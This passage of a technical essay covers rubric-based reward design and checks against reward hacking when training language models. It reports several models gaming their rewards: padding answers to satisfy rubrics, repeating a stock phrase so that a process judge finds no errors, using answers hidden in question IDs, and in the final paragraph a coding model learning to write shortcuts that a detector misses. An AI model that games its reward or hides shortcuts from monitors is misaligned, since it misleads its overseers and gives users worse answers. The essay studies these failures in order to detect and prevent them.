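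This weakness may explain why ProRubric's appropriateness score (36.8) remained well below the untrained model's (54.1). Adding material still raised the score, and responses averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Judges comparing responses without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric was an improvement. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's response in 33% of medical comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80%.

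Imitation worked better on this measure. In the paper, training the same model to copy example responses, each the best of six by rubric score, raised its appropriateness to 66.3. Its coverage was about equal to ProRubric's, but it did worse than the untrained model on tests of medical and scientific knowledge. Picking the best of six responses probably exploits a rubric's weaknesses much less than hundreds of training steps do.

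### The cost of strict groups

The stricter the grouping, the less a model earns for partial progress. Suppose a group has eight criteria and the model meets each one 70% of the time, independently. A weighted sum would give it 70% of the points on average, but it would meet all eight criteria only about 6% of the time. If GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt, then 62% of the time none of them would meet all eight, and the model would learn nothing from those criteria.

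Strict groups of criteria also produce more ties. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that counting yes-or-no verdicts already causes many ties, and grouping leaves fewer possible scores. When ProRubric put all of a question's criteria into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of its GRPO groups. Appropriateness stayed at 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5.

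A badly written failure clause can make a group too strict. In the car accident example, the emergency group fails if the response doesn't tell the person to avoid eating and drinking. A response that sends the person straight to hospital but omits that advice gets the same zero as one that tells them to rest at home. ProRubric automatically checks that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, but not that the clauses make medical sense.

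Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested a less strict alternative called GEAR. A language model first records which criteria depend on others. For example, credit for using evidence might depend on getting the facts right. If the judge gives a criterion the score s, and its prerequisite holds with probability q, the criterion's adjusted score is

s × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

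where λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak dependency and 0.2 for a strong one. With s = 0.9, q = 0.3 and a strong dependency, the adjusted score is 0.40. A hard gate would treat the prerequisite as failed and give 0, while a plain sum would use the full 0.9.

Lv and colleagues trained two models under each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal tasks.

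| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates between criteria | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than no gates, probably because when the judge wrongly fails a prerequisite, the response also loses credit for everything that depends on it. In 300 cases labelled by people, hard gates kept 23% of the credit responses deserved, while GEAR kept 65%. ProRubric's groups may have avoided some of this loss because the judge reads each group together instead of combining separate verdicts.

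ProRubric's success doesn't seem to come from strict scoring either. A version that scored each group from 0 to 3 got 36.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 for coverage, about the same as the yes-or-no version. So a developer can give partial credit within a group, as long as the judge assesses the group as a whole.

### One overall judgment or many separate ones

In the medical training, a judge that read all the criteria and gave one score from 1 to 10 did as well as ProRubric without needing groups. This is holistic scoring guided by a rubric, similar to how Mang and colleagues' judge scored mathematics solutions. It also worked in dialogue, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The science criteria require substantive steps such as derivations, and the judge may struggle to check many of these at once.

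Analytic scoring shows where a solution went wrong. In *Robust Assessment Instrument for Student Problem Solving*, Docktor and Heller (2009) developed a physics rubric with separate scores for describing the problem, choosing principles, applying them, doing the mathematics and organizing the solution. On one test question, several students scored well for choosing principles and for mathematics but badly for applying the principles. An instructor can see from these scores what to teach next, which a single total would not show.

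But dividing a judgment into parts doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. The graders found it hard to score the categories separately. One objected to giving credit for correct mathematics based on "a totally wrong physics approach", which is also the objection to a weighted sum. The same grader had trouble separating the choice of a principle from its application, and another thought that the categories for describing the problem and organizing the solution overlapped. Eight graduate students matched the experts' scores exactly 34% of the time before a short written training exercise and 44% afterwards.

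Examiners can also judge whole scripts without any criteria. In comparative judgement, an expert sees two scripts and chooses the better one. A statistical model then finds the scores that best explain all the choices. It converts the gap between two scripts' scores into the probability that an expert prefers the higher-scoring script, using the same function that ReCode's judge uses to compare two pieces of reasoning. For a gap of one point, that probability is 73%.

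Jones and Inglis, in *The problem of assessing problem solving*, tested this on 750 students aged 14 or 15. They asked four experienced question writers to produce a mathematics exam without worrying about how anyone would mark it. Teachers who reviewed the exam thought it tested problem solving better than an ordinary GCSE paper, but covered less mathematics. Fifteen judges then compared pairs of scripts 3,607 times, so each script appeared in nearly ten comparisons. Five other judges independently judged 250 of the scripts.

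| Measure | Comparative judgement | Mark scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between independent assessments | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with predicted GCSE grades | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The scores from comparative judgement also correlated at 0.86 with the marks. This is impressive because the judges had no mark scheme, ranged from doctoral students to experienced teachers, and were paid on the assumption that they would compare 50 pairs an hour, with each pair 22 pages long. The markers were all teachers with long experience, and they used a 16-page mark scheme.

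The mark scheme was still slightly more reliable, so the experiment doesn't show that open-ended mathematics requires comparative judgement. Judges may also have rewarded presentation. The 13 who answered a survey reported that a well-structured layout influenced them about as much as formal notation did. This would be a serious problem in a training judge, because a model could learn to produce the layout without the mathematics. A holistic score also comes without separate verdicts, so a developer would have more trouble finding out what the model had learned to exploit.

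For training, the best compromise seems to be a judge that rewards each response, or each group of criteria, as a whole and also records a verdict on each criterion for diagnosis. Those verdicts needn't affect the reward.

### Hiding some criteria at each training step

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the weighted sum but randomly leaves out a share of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. A stock phrase or layout that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is left out.

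A grader must score all responses to the same question on the same criteria. Otherwise, two identical responses that meet only the first three of five equally weighted criteria could get different rewards. One scored on criteria 1 to 3 would get 1.0, and one scored on criteria 3 to 5 would get 0.33. GRPO would then reinforce the first and discourage the second, even though they are the same.

*Rubric Dropout* trained models with a cheap judge and checked their quality with a more capable one. These are the more capable judge's average scores late in training, on questions outside the training data.

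| Criteria hidden | Medicine, 8B model | Science, 8B model | Medicine, 4B model | Science, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 | 23.2 | 41.6 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 | 23.9 | 47.0 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 | 26.2 | 43.7 |

Hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, but in medicine, hiding 60% did slightly worse than hiding none. The main benefit was a smaller decline after the model's quality peaked. In science, the larger model fell 21.5 points from its peak with no criteria hidden and 16.4 points with half hidden. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could afford regular checks by the better judge, which cost 20 times as much per word as the training judge, could get much of the benefit by stopping training earlier. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

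Some rubrics state the same requirement twice. If the software hides each criterion 50% of the time, it hides both copies together only 25% of the time. Block Dropout, a variant in the same paper, hides similar criteria together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. Block Dropout did better than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at every model size.

Dropout doesn't solve the problem in the fever example. If it hides two of the five criteria at each step, the urgent-care criterion is missing 40% of the time, and the long response then gets full marks. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout leaves the relative advantages of the responses unchanged when averaged over many steps. It adds the most noise when a response is ahead because of a single criterion, which could make narrow tricks harder to learn. *Rubric Dropout* presents this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

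### Repairing a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, meant to find a rubric's weaknesses before a model can exploit them. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. One judge confirms that the response gets full marks, and another confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric so that the response loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain. The process can run for up to seven rounds.

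In one example, a rubric checks only whether the response names Paris as the capital of France. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better response higher 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad responses in full. The repairs made the criteria more precise without adding many. On one benchmark, the average number per rubric rose from 4.36 to 4.66.

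Yang and colleagues also trained three models with rubrics from several methods. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. On a test that adjusts for response length, one model's win rate was 24.3% with RubricArmor and 22.8% with the next best method. For another model, the rates were 42.4% and 42.2%. RubricArmor needs many language model calls for each rubric, and a mistaken judgment about a defect can introduce a bad criterion.

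RubricArmor also keeps the additive reward, and its search doesn't detect when points on some criteria make up for failing others. An attack counts only if the response gets full marks, so the long response about the baby's fever, which scores 0.7, would never trigger a repair. But the method could find a response that meets all five criteria and doesn't advise urgent care until the last line of several pages. The repaired rubric could require that advice to come first, and a developer could then make that requirement essential.

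## Testing a grading scheme before and during training

RubricArmor looks for bad responses that satisfy a whole rubric. A developer can also test parts of a reward by changing one thing in an existing answer and recalculating its score. Some faults appear only after the model has adapted to the reward, so developers have to run other checks during training.

### Edit existing answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested its medical rewards this way before training. It took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of edit at a time, and recorded the average change in reward on a 100-point scale.

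| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase serves as a control because it keeps the meaning, so the one-point change shows how much rewording alone can move the score. Compared with that change, the weighted sum deducts nothing for the needless test and almost nothing for dropping the key advice. If the effects are additive, a model that replaced its key advice with the name of one relevant item would gain about 6 points.

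Even under ProRubric, dropping the key advice lowers the score by only 2.2 points. The untrained model probably already failed many of the groups containing that advice, so deleting it couldn't lower the score on those groups. It would be worth repeating the deletion on answers that score well.

The test covers only the edits that someone thinks of. In science, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases, yet training on that rubric still made answers less appropriate. Adding correct material that nobody had asked for raised the reward by 10.8 points in science and 18.9 in writing, yet training made the writing answers more appropriate. So the test shows which edits raise a reward, but a model trained on that reward doesn't always end up making them.

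For reasoning, the edits might look like this on the tiling question:

| Start with | Edit | Process score should |
|---|---|---|
| Script A | Reword the steps | Stay the same |
| Script A | Delete 3 × 6 = 18 | Fall |
| Script A | Replace 3 × 6 with 3 + 6 + 3 + 6 | Fall |
| Script A | Change the question to a 3 by 5 floor and keep the working | Fall |
| Script B | Add "A careful analysis of the dimensions confirms this" | Stay the same |

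In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to solutions that two process judges scored from 0 to 1. Harmless rewording lowered the average score by at most 0.04. Adding a false assumption lowered it by 0.78 with one judge but by only 0.15 with the other. Deleting the question lowered it by only 0.07 and 0.20, which is worrying because a judge can't tell whether the working is sound without the question.

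The developer should run each edited answer through the whole reward formula, including the gate. If the outcome has a weight of 0.6 and the process score has a weight of 0.4, a fall of 0.15 in the process score lowers the reward for a right answer by only 0.06. GRPO can still magnify small differences like this. The developer can score unedited answers twice to see how many of these differences are noise.

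The edits need checking too. *HARVE* (2026) keeps the length and structure of a good response when it adds a flaw, so that a judge can't simply react to length. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests a suspected feature by adding it to a low-scoring response and removing it from a high-scoring one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model wrote pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it, and another small model judged them. The verdict changed as intended in only 37.7% of 493 pairs and changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%. Either a bad judge or bad edits could produce this result, so a person should read some of the pairs, as the researchers did here.

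### Have people grade answers from all four cells

Edited answers don't show how often the model makes these mistakes by itself. To find out, people have to grade its real answers.

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 answers and sorts them into four groups by whether the outcome is right and whether the judge gives the process a high score. People then grade 50 answers from each group, 200 in all.

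| Cell | Answers | Graded | Unsound, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high process score | 4,500 | 50 | 5 |
| Right, low process score | 1,500 | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong, high process score | 1,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong, low process score | 3,000 | 50 | 47 |

Among the 100 right answers in the sample, 45 are unsound. But 45% would be a bad estimate of the rate of unsound success, because half the sample comes from a cell that holds only a quarter of the right answers. Weighting each cell by its size gives

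(4,500 × 0.10 + 1,500 × 0.80) ÷ 6,000 = 27.5%

The standard error is

√(0.75² × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50 + 0.25² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.035

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 21% and 34%. Halving the margin would take about four times as many answers.

The top row matters most for a gated reward because its answers earn the most. Its estimate is 10%, with a range of roughly 4% to 21%. The bottom two rows show what the gate leaves unrewarded. If people count a good method with a small slip as sound, about 580 of the 4,000 wrong answers have sound reasoning. The developer can also use people's grades to find right and wrong answers with equally sound reasoning, which are needed to test the judge for outcome bias.

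The graders shouldn't know the outcome either, though the working may reveal it. The developer can shuffle the answers, remove the final result and the checker's verdict, and collect each grade before showing the reference solution.

Hiding which model wrote each answer is also sensible. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), language models judged answers more favourably when a label attributed them to an expert, and their explanations almost never mentioned the label. Someone reading a judge's explanations would therefore miss this bias.

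*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that checking reasoning usually takes more ability than checking an answer, so the graders need to be able to solve the problems. Two people should grade each answer independently, but they may still make the same mistake, and the 7-point margin doesn't account for that. The audit can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of the answers in a cell, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 50 will include none of the affected answers.

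### Compare judges and outcomes during training

*Rubric Dropout* tested its grading scheme during training by having the training judge and a stronger judge from another company score the same answers every 20 steps, using questions outside the training data. In medicine, with no criteria hidden, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%.

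A widening gap between the two judges' scores is a warning sign, whatever the gap's size. A strict judge may always score 30 points below a lenient one, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The comparison could still mislead if the stronger judge gets worse at grading the model's new style, so people should read some of the cases where the judges disagree.

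Two judges who apply the same rubric will both miss whatever it leaves out. To catch what they miss, the stronger judge can compare new answers with old ones without seeing the rubric. It may do better when it sees several answers together. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.2 detected 63% of reward hacks when it compared several attempts and 45% when it saw them one at a time.

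These checks have to start early. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its medical training with a weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

If software can check the outcome, an easier test is to plot the process score alongside accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on competition problems using only a process judge's score as the reward. With one judge, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With another, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to reply to everything with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no errors for the judge to find.

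They then reworded the first model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Before training, rewording had hardly affected the scores given by a larger judge from the same family. In training, a model can learn phrases that raise a judge's scores but seldom appear in ordinary answers, so it makes sense to repeat the editing test on answers written during training.

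When the process score rises but accuracy stays flat, the model may be explaining more clearly the answers it already gets right, which is what a gated process score is meant to encourage. But the average score among right answers can also rise just because the model stops solving the hardest questions, so the developer should track scores on a fixed set of questions.

### Check whether the model is still learning the rubric

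Mahmoud and colleagues designed the self-internalization gap as a cheaper warning sign that needs no judge. At each check, they put the rubric in the prompt and have the model write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the model finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

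Both averages are per token. Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it. The gap is ln 0.45 − ln 0.60, or about −0.29. If training raises the 0.45 to 0.55, the gap shrinks to about −0.09. The model has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

In all four main training runs, the gap correlated with the score from the panel of stronger judges at between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could stop training when the gap starts to widen again and go back to the best saved version. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run.

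The practical benefit was modest, though. In medicine with the weak judge, across three model sizes, stopping training at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

The gap can't show whether the rubric is good. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original medical model's answers. It also doesn't identify which criterion went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues tested it only in medicine and science. In mathematics, a detailed rubric might reveal much of the solution, so the gap could partly measure how well the model copies.

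### Measure how early the model could have answered

None of these checks reliably catches a model that finds the answer by a shortcut and then writes a plausible derivation. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tests for such shortcuts by cutting the reasoning off at different points and making the model answer immediately. Its score, called TRACE, is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the reasoning kept.

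Suppose a model works out the price of the tiles in one case, and in another finds £126 hidden in the question's ID number:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the price | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Uses the hidden answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

An answer counts as suspicious if its area is larger than the average for the model before training.

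Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks, such as an answer disguised as a problem number or a checker that accepted any negative number. In one mathematics test, TRACE reached an F1 close to 1.0, while a much larger language model that read the full reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In the matching coding test, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1. TRACE also helped the researchers find a loophole. They split the answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it identified the problem numbers.

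The method wouldn't catch script D. Adding the sides takes as much work as multiplying them, so the right answer appears just as late as in script A. The method can also raise false alarms on questions the model can answer at once or guess from a few options, and on easy questions where the model keeps writing after it has the answer. If the model was already cheating before training, the threshold will be too high. The planted loopholes were also simpler than many real ones.

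Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, adapted the idea for questions that have no checker. Instead of using a reward, they compare each early answer with the model's own final answer. On 50 school mathematics problems, a small model typically settled on its final answer after 73% of its reasoning, or after 3% if the prompt contained the answer. Part of this difference comes from the test itself, because the answer was still in the prompt when they made the model answer early. The method also needs many extra answers for each solution, so it suits audits better than constant monitoring.

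### Match the change to the warning

| Warning | Change to try first |
|---|---|
| Dropping the key advice costs almost nothing | Make that advice essential |
| Naming an item pays without analysis | Group the criteria, or require the analysis explicitly |
| Rewording matters as much as a real error | Replace the judge, or average several of its scores |
| The judge gives unsound right answers high scores | Improve the judge or its rubric |
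| The judge spots unsound right answers, but they still earn a lot | Lower the weight on the outcome |
| Many wrong answers contain sound work | Give credit up to the first error |
| The stronger judge's score falls while the training judge's rises | Go back to an earlier version and replace the training judge |
| Judges without the rubric prefer the older answers | Add penalties for false or needless material |
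| The process score rises while accuracy stalls and the stronger judge sees no improvement | Add a gate, or reduce the process weight if there is one already |
| The self-internalization gap starts to widen | Stop, then use the other checks to find the cause |
| The model could have earned the reward almost immediately | Look for leaked answers and faults in the checker |

Fixing one problem in a grading scheme may leave another in place. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a criterion for appropriateness to the weighted sum, a needless test went from raising the score by 0.3 points to lowering it by 4.6. Dropping the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.5. Repeating the editing test after each change is an easy way to find remaining problems before another training run.

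Disagreements between judges can also guide changes to a rubric's wording. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a language model rewrites a rubric for medical notes after seeing eight notes scored by both the training judge and a more trusted one. It must justify every substantive change with a disagreement on one of those notes. Some of the new rubrics gave the lowest possible score to any note with an invented vital sign.

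Wang and colleagues expect that making a successful check part of the reward, for example by penalizing answers with a high TRACE score, would teach the model to hide its shortcuts until the end of its reasoning, although they didn't test this. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), a coding model trained against a text-based detector learned to write shortcuts the detector missed. Another detector that wasn't part of the reward still flagged 96% of them.
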